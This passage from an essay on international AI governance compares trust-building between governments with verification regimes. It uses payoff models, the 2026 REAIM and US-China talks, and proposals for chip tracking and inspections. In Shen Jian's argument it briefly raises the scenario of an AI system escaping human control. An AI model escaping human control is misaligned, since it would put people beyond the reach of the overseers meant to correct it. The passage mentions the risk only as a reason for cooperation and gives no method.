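If the developer complies and the user trusts blindly, without looking at the regulator's record, a regulator that enforces the rules earns 4 − 0.5 = 3.5, while an idle one earns 4. More generally, enforcing changes the regulator's payoff by −c − x(1 − y)v, where c is the cost of enforcement, v the cost of punishment, x the share of users who trust and y the share of developers who comply. This change is negative for all values of x and y, so idleness spreads among regulators no matter how heavily developers are fined. Once regulators are idle, developers stop complying because they earn 4 by ignoring the rules and 3.5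 by following them. Users keep using unsafe systems if they still get some benefit from them, and otherwise stop.

Now suppose users trust conditionally, adopting AI only when the regulator has a good reputation. An idle regulator then gets nothing, while an enforcing one still gets 3.5. Developers who face enforcement earn 3.5 by complying and 2.5 by cutting corners, so they comply, and users get safe systems.

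| Regulator's payoff when the developer complies | Enforces | Does not enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Blind trust, enforcement costs 0.5 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Conditional trust, enforcement costs 0.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Conditional trust, enforcement costs 5 | −1 | 0 |

The model never mixes blind and conditional users, but its numbers can be used to estimate the effect of mixing them. An idle regulator would keep only the funding that comes from blind users. If developers were complying, the regulator would therefore be better off enforcing once more than one user in eight was conditional, so a minority of conditional users could protect everyone else.

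Alalawi and colleagues also tried having governments reward regulators for each violation they catch. Under some conditions, this leads to a cycle in which enforcement makes developers comply, regulators relax because there are no violations to catch, and developers go back to cutting corners. Conditional users prevent this cycle because they keep rewarding enforcement even after developers comply.

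Conditional trust fails when enforcement is too expensive, as the last row of the table shows. Alalawi and colleagues think high costs are plausible for the most advanced models, because evaluators have to compete with AI companies for experts and computing power. They recommend that governments pay for the experts and computing power evaluators need.

The model also gives each player only two options, and it leaves out competition between countries' regulators and much of the race between companies. It assumes that users know the regulator's reputation before they decide whether to adopt AI, that they are free to refuse, and that the regulator's income depends on how many people adopt it. But the victims of a cyberattack may never have used the AI tool behind it, so they cannot discipline anyone by refusing to adopt it. In international security, the discerning users would mostly have to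 be governments, which could withhold money or cooperation from a lax inspectorate but might also withhold them from a strict one.

The result may also depend on how the players behave. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) put language models in the players' roles and found that they tended to trust and comply less than the theory's players do, and that conditional trust could damage cooperation. Language models may not behave like citizens or officials, though, and nobody has yet tested the original prediction on real regulators. The theory's account of incentives is still useful because it shows that the public, or some of it, matters more than the slogan "institutions first" suggests. Institutions stay trustworthy partly because some people would abandon them if they weren't.

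### What makes a body trustworthy

Conditional users need grounds for judging an institution. Maggetti summarises research which finds that public institutions earn trust through open and accountable procedures, competent work and good results. A new body has no results to show, so its designers have to rely on procedure and competence.

*Independence* would mean that the imaginary testing body could publish findings its funders dislike. Fixed terms and secure budgets give national regulators some protection. An international body depends on governments for money and usually for nominations, so it would need enough funders to survive losing any one of them. Its members would also have to act without instructions from their own governments, as members of the UN scientific panel are meant to do by serving in a personal capacity.

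Competence is hard to combine with independence, because many of the people who understand the most advanced models work for the companies that make them. A rule against all industry ties would keep most of these people out. Narrower conflict-of-interest rules can instead require members to declare employers, shares and research funding, and to step aside when the body examines a model in which they have a stake. An international body should also ask about ties to governments, because someone who advises a defence ministry has an interest in what the body finds about a rival's models and may not be allowed to disclose that role.

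Transparency has limits in security work. A full account of how a model broke into a power station's controls would help the next attacker, but the body could still publish who ran the tests, what methods they used, how certain they were and who disagreed. Alalawi and colleagues suggest that regulators announce their planned tests in advance, which would also make it harder to drop a test that produced an unwelcome result. Detail alone does not help much, and Maggetti cites an experiment in which very detailed information about an AI's workings sometimes confused people.

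*Review* by outsiders catches mistakes, and including reviewers from rival states could make it harder for either side to dismiss an unwelcome finding. *Accountability* requires someone who can demand an explanation and impose consequences. Courts and parliaments can do this inside a country. Internationally, the obvious overseers are governments, but the body needs to be independent of them. A partial solution would be to let governments remove members for misconduct or waste but never for a finding, and to let academies of science judge the scientific methods.

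### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

A body can have all these features and still have its reports go unread. Cash, Clark and colleagues proposed a test for when expert knowledge influences decisions in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002). They restated it in a journal article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003). That article drew on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, a study of eruption warnings.

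Information has *credibility* if its audience considers it scientifically adequate. It has *salience*, or policy relevance, if it bears on a choice the audience faces and arrives in time. It has *legitimacy* if the audience thinks the process behind it was fair and took account of different interests. This is legitimacy in the empirical sense, and all three qualities are judgements by an audience. The test therefore predicts whether a report will have influence, but a cleverly fraudulent report could pass it, so it complements O'Neill's criteria and cannot replace them.

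Cash and colleagues argue that information has to reach a threshold on each quality with several audiences at once, and that excelling in one quality does not make up for failing in another. Governments largely ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment, a scientific review meant for the parties to the UN biodiversity treaty, because it answered questions that did not interest them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) put credibility first in its early years, and participants from developing countries began to ask why so few of their scientists were involved.

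The difficulty is that the three qualities pull against each other:

- Bringing officials in to choose the questions makes a report more relevant, but it can look as if politics has influenced the science.
- Isolating the scientists protects their credibility, but they may then study questions that no decision depends on, and those left out may consider the process unfair.
- Including more countries and groups makes the process fairer, but it can shift the subject away from what a particular audience needs, or make the science look like a negotiation.

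A report on AI-assisted cyberattacks would face all of these problems. Intelligence agencies know which questions matter most, but their involvement would make other states doubt the answers.

Adding scientists from developing countries can at once supply missing knowledge, raise more relevant questions and make the process fairer. Involving different groups at different stages can also help. The US National Assessment of climate change first asked regional groups what it should study, then left the analysis to experts.

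Cash and colleagues found another solution in south-western Nebraska, where farmers and state officials needed to know how fast they were draining an aquifer. The farmers and officials chose the questions, such as what would happen under a cap on pumping. Government and university scientists built the models under peer review, and two local officials acted as go-betweens. Between them, they answered to voters and local committees as well as to state agencies and the university, so neither side could easily regard them as the other's agents. Several districts in Texas had no such link, and when they wanted to limit pumping, they lacked the evidence to persuade their constituents. In international health, *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* describes the organisation's staff as similar go-betweens for scientists and decision-makers.

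An AI testing body could employ go-betweens of this kind, but they may have a harder job than in Nebraska, where farmers and water officials shared an aquifer and wanted it to last. Rival governments may prefer a finding that embarrasses the other side. Cash and colleagues also found no formula for striking the balance.

### Who chooses the design, and who believes the result

Building institutions first leaves experts and officials in charge of the process, and many of their choices look technical but depend on values. For example, the testing body must decide how sure to be before it raises an alarm, which means weighing false alarms against missed attacks. Maggetti accepts that such choices are political, and would include civil society and citizens' representatives among those who oversee the rules. Supporters can also point out that people who disagree about AI often agree about procedure.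 Few people, for instance, would defend letting testers own shares in the company whose model they are testing.

These replies only partly answer the objection. A competent and honest body may still have no right to decide how much risk other people should run. Under the argument from consent, the public still has a claim to set the body's purposes and limits, even if experts then design the procedures.

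The other weakness is that a trustworthy institution may achieve little if nobody believes it. O'Neill describes being trustworthy without being trusted as "very miserable", and in security people could die if a warning is disbelieved. Supporters can answer that the institution doesn't have to convince the whole public. It has to convince the regulators, companies and power-grid operators who can act on a warning about a dangerous model, and they are better placed than most people to examine the evidence. Supporters can add that publicity works equally well for bad institutions, so trying to win trust directly gives people no reason to think an institution deserves it.

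Trust may also grow as an institution builds a track record. Cash and colleagues note that credibility changes as people find out whether the scientists were right. *How to demonstrate trustworthy use of AI in public services* examines an Australian government department whose AI system won wide acceptance, and attributes this partly to "radical honesty", thorough testing and human discretion in decisions. The study contrasts it with another Australian government system that people widely distrusted. This is encouraging, but it is one domestic success, and citizens deal with such departments directly. Few people will ever deal with an international AI inspectorate, and its best work may be invisible, because an attack prevented by a warning leaves little evidence.

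The body has to exist before it can build any record. Inspectors would need access to laboratories and data centres, and a government that expects its rival to cheat, or to use the inspections for spying, has little reason to let them in. Mixed teams and strict limits on what inspectors may take away would reduce the danger, but the governments would first have to agree on those terms.

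## The case for building trust between governments first

UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, closed its first Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics on 28 March 2025 with a panel on building trust. UNIDIR's programme, *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2025* (2025), lists six diplomats, from China, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Pakistan and South Korea. They were asked what single action they would take to build trust between countries. Shen Jian, a Chinese disarmament ambassador, replied that governments need to "define a line of national security" in controlling exports of advanced technology, according to UN News' *AI's 'Oppenheimer moment'*. Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands thought governments should consider AI together with cyber, quantum and space technology.

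The others were more concerned with who should talk and how. In *Trust by Design*, Marijan (2025) reports that they agreed with Shen on the need for trust and saw multilateral talks as the answer to distrust. Bilal Ahmad of Pakistan wanted the talks to include the strongest military and technological powers as well as countries from different regions and at different levels of development. In *Benchmark I*, Afina and Mannsperger record that Song Si-jin of South Korea warned that comparisons with older arms control could hide real differences. These answers require little of the speaker's own government; Washington, for instance, would have to draw Shen's line.

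The case for starting with governments is that the most powerful states have to rely on each other a little before an international inspectorate can begin work.

### China's argument and the American reply

Shen gave the fullest version of this case at the conference. In Afina and Mannsperger's summary, trust is scarce and indispensable. If the major AI powers distrust each other, each will develop AI alone, without common rules or knowledge of what the others are doing. Shen called the likely result "technological feudalism". Shen's case also holds that people should learn to trust each other before they build superintelligent machines, because a system that escaped human control would threaten every bloc.

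Shen puts much of the blame on export controls. Beijing sees them as an attempt to hold back China's development, and sees reported American pressure on other countries to adopt similar controls as confirmation. Shen adds that if the world splits into separate technological systems, the existing talks on autonomous weapons and AI safety will lose the common ground they depend on.

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The Commerce Department justified the restrictions by saying that China could use the chips to modernise its armed forces, develop weapons of mass destruction and abuse human rights. The same chip can train a medical model or a targeting system, and the seller cannot reliably find out which it was used for. The American view is therefore that the controls are a response to distrust that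 already existed, and that lifting them to win goodwill would give a rival technology that the United States could not take back.

American officials also believe that their lead in AI helps diplomacy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that keeping the lead was "of utmost importance" and that the lead was the reason Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails at all (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

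The two positions are closer than they sound. Anyone who asks for a line accepts that some exports should be restricted. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian at the Thematic Debate* (Shen, 2025), delivered at the UN in October 2025, Shen again objected only to "undue" controls. But agreeing that a line should exist doesn't settle where to put it when the product has so many uses, and neither government has much reason to accept the other's answer.

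In Geneva, Shen had presented trust as a condition for governing AI. In the October speech at the UN, Shen also reversed that order, saying that regulating military AI would help to promote trust. Marijan holds both views, that states need trust before they can agree on rules and that they gain trust by keeping them. If that is right, governments that want to put trust first can only begin with the steps that require the least trust.

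### What the two conferences settled

UNIDIR published Afina and Mannsperger's stocktaking of the 2025 discussions in time for a second conference in June 2026. Speakers of all kinds agreed in those discussions that AI is developing faster than international rules. Many also thought that existing international law applies to military AI, and that the people who buy and use these systems now need detailed guidance as well as general principles.

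Participants had not settled whether existing law is enough, and some doubted that the laws of war contain any precise duty to keep a human involved. They also differed over where to negotiate. Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy criticised the REAIM summits, arguing that countries left out of a text keep both the motive and the standing to contest it. Singapore's defence ministry complained that training for other countries often dwells on AI's risks and leaves them poorly placed to judge the technology for themselves.

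Some of the trouble in unofficial talks between Chinese and American experts came from language. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University described long confusion caused by a single Chinese term that covers both "AI safety" and "AI security". The two delegations also understood "automatic" and "autonomous" differently.

The stocktaking says that verification must come after trust-building, a claim taken from a five-minute talk by Joon Baek of Columbia University. Governments did not agree to this position, although the passage reads like a conclusion of the conference. People who would rather rely on verification than on trust reject it.

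The second conference included half an hour on how the United States and China might develop norms for AI and national security, with Xiao among the speakers, according to the agenda in UNIDIR's *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2026* (2026). No session had trust-building in its title. The speakers also included Rafael Grossi, the head of the UN's nuclear inspectorate, and a Russian diplomat. The only Russian speaker at the first conference was an academic. Shen and Song returned for the last panel. UNIDIR (2026) describes the event as a space for dialogue and practical exchange, and lists no points on which the participants agreed.

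Neither programme names an American official as a speaker. The conferences may have helped other governments understand China's position, but they could do little to build trust between Beijing and Washington when only one of the two governments had officials speaking.

### How confidence-building measures work

Rival governments have built trust in small steps before. Moscow and Washington agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states from both Cold War blocs and outside them agreed to give three weeks' notice of military manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. At Stockholm in 1986 they lowered the threshold to 13,000, extended the notice to six weeks, and accepted inspections that the host could not refuse. As Marijan explains, such measures reassured each side that a routine activity was not cover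 for an attack.

The same tools could work for military AI. Suppose a country wants to test a fleet of self-steering patrol boats near waters its neighbour also claims.

1. The two navies first agree on *shared terms*. "Autonomous" might mean that a boat steers itself but cannot fire without an order from a person.
2. The country *publishes its doctrine* for the boats, including who may authorise fire and who can call the boats back.
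3. It *notifies* the neighbour some weeks ahead of the place, the dates and the number of boats.
4. *Observers* from the neighbour's navy watch the exercise and see how the crews give orders.
5. One boat misreads a buoy and crosses the disputed line. Over an *incident channel*, a duty officer tells a named counterpart within minutes that this is a fault and that the boat is turning back.

Without these steps, the neighbour's commanders might mistake the stray boat for the start of an attack. Marijan gives a similar example with a drone and adds that AI shortens the time officers have to work out what is going on.

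Marijan wants countries to report regularly on their military AI, including their doctrine, the kinds of systems they use and any accidents or near misses. The reports would go to an international registry, perhaps under the UN, and a neutral body such as the Red Cross could hold and assess the data. Before using AI in decisions about force, militaries would also examine how it affects human judgement, including the operators' workload, how the system fails and who has authority to stop it. Regional agreements could deal with particular dangers, and some Asian countries, for example, might agree to keep autonomous vessels away from disputed borders.

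Almost all of these measures are voluntary, so the registry would contain only what each government chose to submit. Marijan concedes that such measures cannot solve deliberate deception or deep political distrust, but expects pressure on countries that stay out to grow as more join.

Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai focuses on nuclear war. *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* (Jiang, 2025) suggests that China and the United States explore a promise not to attack AI inside each other's nuclear command systems. Under Jiang's proposal, they would also keep nuclear weapons off unmanned craft, starting in places such as the Taiwan Strait, and set up new hotlines for emergencies when a cyberattack has cut normal communications. Jiang admits that these steps would fall well short of assurances that each side could verify.

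### A game of restraint

A simple game shows when more trust would change what a government does. Two states each decide whether to hold back from a dangerous military use of AI or race ahead with it. They choose at the same time, without seeing each other's choice. The table gives the payoffs for the state that chooses the row.

| | The other shows restraint | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Show restraint | 4 | 0 |
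| Race | 3 | 2 |

This is the stag hunt, which Landemore and Tang used to describe the AI race. Let *p* be a state's estimate of the chance that the other will show restraint. Its own restraint is then worth 4*p* on average, while racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is at least as good when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, or when *p* is at least two-thirds. A state that puts the chance at 60% expects 2.4 from restraint and 2.6 from racing, so it races. At 70%, it expects 2.8 from restraint and 2.7 from racing, so it holds back.

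In this game, lack of trust is the problem. Two governments that both want restraint will race if each thinks the other is as likely to race as to hold back.

Confidence-building measures can help in three ways. Most obviously, they give evidence about a state's intentions, but only if a state bent on racing would be less willing to take the same step. Suppose a government thinks a rival is equally likely to be restrained or racing. Publishing a doctrine is easy, so perhaps nine in ten restrained states would do it and eight in ten racing ones. If the rival publishes one, the government should raise its estimate that the rival is restrained from 50% to about 53%, and it still races. Inviting observers is harder to fake. If eight in ten restrained states would do that but only two in ten racing ones, the estimate rises to 80%, well past the threshold for holding back.

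The measures can also prevent mistakes. A government may be 75% sure that its rival means to hold back. If there is a one in five chance that an accident will look like cheating and provoke even a well-meaning rival to race, the chance that the rival holds back falls to 60%. An incident channel could keep it above two-thirds, even if neither side came to like the other more.

They can also reduce the harm from misplaced trust. If early warning let a deceived state recover some of its losses, raising its payoff from 0 to 1, a state would need only an even chance that the other would hold back in order to do the same.

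The result changes if the payoff for racing alone is 5, which is more than the 4 for mutual restraint. The expected payoff from racing is then 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which exceeds 4*p* for every possible value of *p*. Even a state certain of its rival's restraint would race, because it would get 5 instead of 4. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma, in which no degree of trust is enough to make restraint the better choice.

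Restraint is still possible if the states play repeatedly and each can punish cheating. With these payoffs, threatening to race forever after any cheating is enough to deter it if both states value the next round at least a third as much as the present one. But they must be able to detect cheating, and there must be a next round. Jiang mentions experts who think AI favours the attacker so heavily that a first strike could prevent any retaliation. A government that believed this might not expect a next round.

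How much a state gains by racing alone probably depends on the subject. A state gains little by secretly letting a machine launch its nuclear weapons, or by hiding that terrorists have stolen a model. It might gain a great deal from a lead in the most capable models or the chips to train them. If so, trust-building should produce agreements about accidents, nuclear command and misuse by criminals, but few or none about chips.

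### REAIM and the US-China talks in 2026

The third REAIM summit met in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Its outcome text invites governments to take most of the steps in the patrol-boat example (REAIM, 2026): share their policies, hold joint tabletop exercises, explore visits to each other's facilities and consider arrangements for crisis communication. All of these steps are voluntary, and visits would take place only "where feasible and consistent with national security".

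Of the 85 states at the summit, 35 at first signed the joint declaration on military use of AI, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45 signatories, including three nuclear-armed countries, Britain, France and Pakistan. The other six nuclear-armed countries, China, India, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States, are not on the list. Of the six countries on UNIDIR's trust-building panel, only China, which had argued hardest for trust, did not endorse the declaration.

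| REAIM summit | States endorsing the outcome | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 45 | No | No |

The comparison with the earlier summits comes from *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), written at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. The paper also notes that the text left out three of the five main recommendations of REAIM's own expert commission, including a binding agreement to keep humans in control of the use of nuclear weapons. So far, the record does not support Marijan's hope that openness will put pressure on the countries that stay out.

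The United States and China, the two largest AI powers, agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start new discussions on AI safety. In July, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported former American officials' view that such talks could give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses. That gives Washington a reason to talk to China even without trusting it, but it also gives China a reason to disclose little.

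The first official session took place in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two sides agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese announcement in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) used "artificial intelligence".

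In a speech on 10 November, covered by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the US expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He warned against illusions about their differences. Donald Trump had said in September that new guardrails were unwelcome if they endangered American leadership, which suggests that the US government sees large gains from racing alone.

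Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told an interviewer that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and Joe Biden, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But "involved" may not mean much, because even a cursory check would satisfy the wording. Marijan cites reporting from Gaza that some Israeli operators spent about 20 seconds on each target an AI system recommended, often only to confirm that it was a man. Israel has not disclosed its procedures, so outsiders don't know how typical this was.

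The leaders made no comparable progress on chips. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reported that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained after the Shenzhen meeting, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed new American curbs among the coming tests of the relationship. This pattern is roughly what the game predicts. It also weakens Shen's claim about export controls, because the controls did not stop the two governments from agreeing to talk about accidents, though they may have kept those talks shallow.

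### Do good relations come first?

A sceptic can draw the opposite conclusion from the same record, that governments adopt confidence-building measures once relations have improved. The AI talks of 2026 came as trade relations improved, and the first session was part of a trade negotiation. REAIM lost support as relations worsened between the United States and China, and between the United States and Europe over Greenland. RSIS counts both among the reasons for the lost momentum. About two-thirds of the countries that endorsed the text are European, and few of them pose much of a military threat to each other.

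Existing channels have also failed when they were needed. China suspended several sets of military talks with the United States in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The following February, American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, and Beijing declined a call from the American defence secretary. Unofficial talks may not influence policy either. Jiang says that experts from the two countries warned of the risk of cyberattacks on nuclear command systems, but their points never reached official policy.

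The history of the Cold War only partly supports the sceptic. The Helsinki measures came during a period of détente, and the Stockholm ones when Mikhail Gorbachev was looking for better relations with the West, so peace might have lasted without them. But the two governments that set up the hotline were hostile to each other and had just come close to nuclear war. Fear was enough to bring them to an agreement.

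No one can rerun the Cold War without its notifications and observers, so the general question of cause and effect will probably stay open. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that confidence-building measures can be worth having even if they create no goodwill, because they can stop an accident from destroying what little there is. In the game, an incident channel prevented a misreading without changing either state's intentions.

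The narrower claim supports starting with accidents and misuse, where neither side gains much by cheating, and looking for something other than trust where one side would gain. It does not show that trust between governments should come before everything else. Understandings between leaders are also easy to lose. Trump and Xi reached theirs in private meetings, so the argument that public support makes agreements durable applies here too.

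The new incident channel will be a fair test of the case for building trust first. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert. The two governments could settle both points while relations are warm. It will be harder during a quarrel for one government to report its own embarrassing failure and for the other to believe the report.

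## The case for relying on verification instead of trust

The new incident channel between Washington and Beijing will work only if each government believes what the other reports. Advocates of verification prefer agreements that require less trust. A government that doubts its rival can still accept a limit on AI if it expects to discover cheating in time to respond. If the rival also expects cheating to be discovered in time, it has less reason to cheat.

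Enemies have made agreements that relied on verification instead of trust before. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their intermediate-range missiles, and each let the other's inspectors permanently monitor the outside of one of its missile plants. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider strong verification crucial whether governments "trust but verify" or "distrust and verify". The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* also draws a comparison with nuclear disarmament, and predicts that AI arms control will fail without a means of verification.

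The idea has support in China too. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong of Tsinghua University calls for rigorous tests before a model's release and tamper-evident records of what it does afterwards. In November 2026, a group of Chinese and Western researchers examined how the US and China could develop verification tools that both would trust (Shih, Song and colleagues, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*).

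### What checking changes

In the restraint game, a state needs less confidence that its rival will hold back if early warning raises the payoff for being deceived from 0 to 1. The minimum probability falls from two-thirds to one half. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is now worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*. Racing is still worth 2 + *p*, so restraint is at least as good when *p* is one half or more.

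*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes such warning as a weaker bargain than a cap on capabilities, but still useful, because both sides can keep developing AI while surprises do them less harm. The bargain fails if the payoff from racing alone is 5 instead of 3. Racing is then worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 1 + 3*p* however much the state trusts its rival. Daley similarly concludes, without the algebra, that a leader that expects a durable monopoly has no reason to accept monitoring that would weaken its advantage.

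Detection can still support restraint in this harder case if the game repeats and cheating ends the agreement for good. Let *q* be the chance that checks expose a cheat in any round, and *d* the value a state puts on the next round relative to this one. If only the checks would reveal cheating, a state does at least as well by keeping the agreement when 2*dq* ≥ 1 − *d*. A state that values the next round at 80% of this one will comply even if the checks succeed only one time in eight. If it values the next round at 50%, they must succeed at least half the time. Quite imperfect verification can therefore deter a patient government, but it will not deter one that expects to win outright before the next round.

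### What an agreement would have to check

Daley describes a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any training run, the computation that produces a model, above a certain size. A joint secretariat would compare records from the chips with inventories of who owns them, and ask for access when the two did not match. The countries would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what its consequences would be.

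To enforce such a rule, inspectors would have to establish four things:

- where the advanced AI chips are
- whether the declared data centres are doing what their operators say
- whether anyone has a large data centre that nobody declared
- whether the model that passed its safety tests is the one the company released

Scher and Thiergart propose finding chips by tracking them from the factory rather than by searching for secret buildings, because few companies make them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) limits its proposals to projects that use thousands of chips for several months. This leaves university laboratories and most businesses alone, but the methods would do little against a small group misusing an existing model.

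Tests before release are harder to verify than the size of a training run. Each side would need to know that the other had submitted the right model, and neither would want the test to reveal its secrets. Both problems may have technical solutions, but the tests are still poor at measuring what advanced models can do. That might get better if an agreement slowed development, according to the *Summary* (2026) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Baker and colleagues add that verification can show whether a party kept a rule, but not whether the rule makes anyone safer.

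### The methods and their readiness

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification: features inside the chips, two kinds of external device, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. The table combines these with the simpler methods in Scher and Thiergart.

| Method | How it works | Readiness | Whom a doubting state must rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Companies or governments report their sites, training runs and test results | Some countries already require reports from companies | The party making the report |
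| Inspections | Visitors count chips and set up cameras | Possible now, with the host's permission | The inspectors, and the host for access |
| Chip location | The time a chip takes to answer distant servers shows roughly where it is | Needs more secure chips | Chip makers |
| Chip records | Security features log what the chip has run | Some features are common; the full system is research | Chip makers |
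| Monitoring hardware | Devices outside the chip record its data traffic or power use | Research | Whoever builds and vets the devices |
| Whistleblower protection | Staff can report breaches safely | Could start soon; effect uncertain | Employees willing to speak |
| National intelligence | Agencies look for undeclared activity | Exists; effect uncertain | The agencies |

None of the international texts on AI described so far requires states to accept any of these checks. There is more activity within countries, much of it voluntary. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that leading American companies had agreed to standards that include independent audits. *Verification of Frontier AI* (United Nations, 2025), a brief from the Secretary-General's scientific advisers, mentions American, European and Chinese rules under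 which developers report on their own systems, and warns that such reports do not replace outside checks.

Chip records and monitoring hardware would let inspectors account for how a data centre's chips were used. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. Suppose its operator declares the work the chips did, and inspectors confirm a sample by rerunning it on computers both sides trust. If the confirmed work accounts for 6.9 million chip-hours, the remaining 300,000 would be too few for a banned training run that needs 5 million. Inspectors would then have to add up the unexplained hours at every other site. The method is laborious and requires a neutral computing facility that does not yet exist, but nobody would have to hand over a model to a rival government.

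Whistleblower programmes need no new technology. Engineers on a secret project may fear what they are building, and the possibility that one of them will talk is a deterrent to such projects. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), therefore protects people who report violations. Its notes also discuss paying them, and the risk that other governments would see this as paying citizens to defect.

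Opinions differ on how soon the technical methods could be ready. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that most needed years of research. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report that deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions, finds that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology, and could check compliance with rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. These views are compatible, but on either one, much of the technology is not ready now. In a forum post of 1 December 2026, *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville), who disclaims expertise, writes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean switching data centres off and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would make an agreement safer, and also cheaper because the data centres could reopen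 for permitted work.

### How many data centres to inspect

Suppose 100 data centres are on the declared list and 5 of them are breaking the rules. Inspectors visit 20, which they choose at random. The chance that they miss all five offenders is

(80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.32,

so they find at least one about 68% of the time. With 40 visits the figure rises to about 93%. Doubling the number of inspections does not double the chance of detection, but a fairly small inspectorate can still make widespread cheating risky.

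These figures assume that inspectors recognise every breach they see and that no site is missing from the list. The results change a good deal under less favourable conditions:

| Chance of finding at least one breach | 20 inspections | 40 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Five sites in breach, all recognisable | 68% | 93% |
| Five sites in breach, each recognised half the time | 41% | 68% |
| One site in breach, recognisable | 20% | 40% |

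Repeating inspections helps with the last case. If a single site stays in breach for five years and inspectors draw a new sample of 20 each year, they have about a 67% chance of visiting it at least once. But nobody can find an undeclared data centre by sampling declared ones, so a government needs chip tracking, intelligence or an informant to find it.

Verification can also lead to false accusations. Suppose a monitoring device correctly flags 90% of the sites in breach and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If 5 of 100 sites are in breach, it produces on average 4.5 correct alarms and 4.75 false ones. Since about half of its alarms are false, an alarm is a good reason to send inspectors but too weak a basis for sanctions.

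### The comparison with nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, does much of what an AI inspectorate would do. Countries that have given up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty declare their nuclear material. Inspectors measure it, compare the results with the operator's records, and install seals and cameras. Advanced chips resemble uranium in some ways that would help inspectors, since both are physical goods with few producers. A large data centre is also hard to hide because of the electricity it uses.

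Nuclear inspectors have a clearer idea of what to look for than AI inspectors would. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that amount will be no more dangerous next year. A fixed limit on the size of AI training runs, however, would allow more capable models over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same computation. Inspectors can also use instruments to identify plutonium by its radiation, but they can't tell how a chip is being used by looking at it.

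The safeguards failed badly at undeclared sites. Iraq accepted regular inspections in the 1980s while it ran a secret weapons programme, which came to light only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA responded in 1997 with a model protocol that gives inspectors wider access and more information in countries that adopt it. An AI agreement would need similar powers from the start, and the draft treaty treats inspections at suspicious sites as critical.

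An AI agreement would also differ politically from most nuclear safeguards, which apply to countries without nuclear weapons, because it would have to bind the United States and China, which lead the field. Treaties between Washington and Moscow are a closer parallel, and their record is mixed. New START, which took effect in 2011, allowed each side 18 inspections a year at the other's nuclear bases. Inspections stopped during the pandemic and never resumed, Russia suspended its participation in 2023 after relations collapsed over Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Verification had allowed the two governments to limit their weapons without much trust, but only while both wanted the arrangement.

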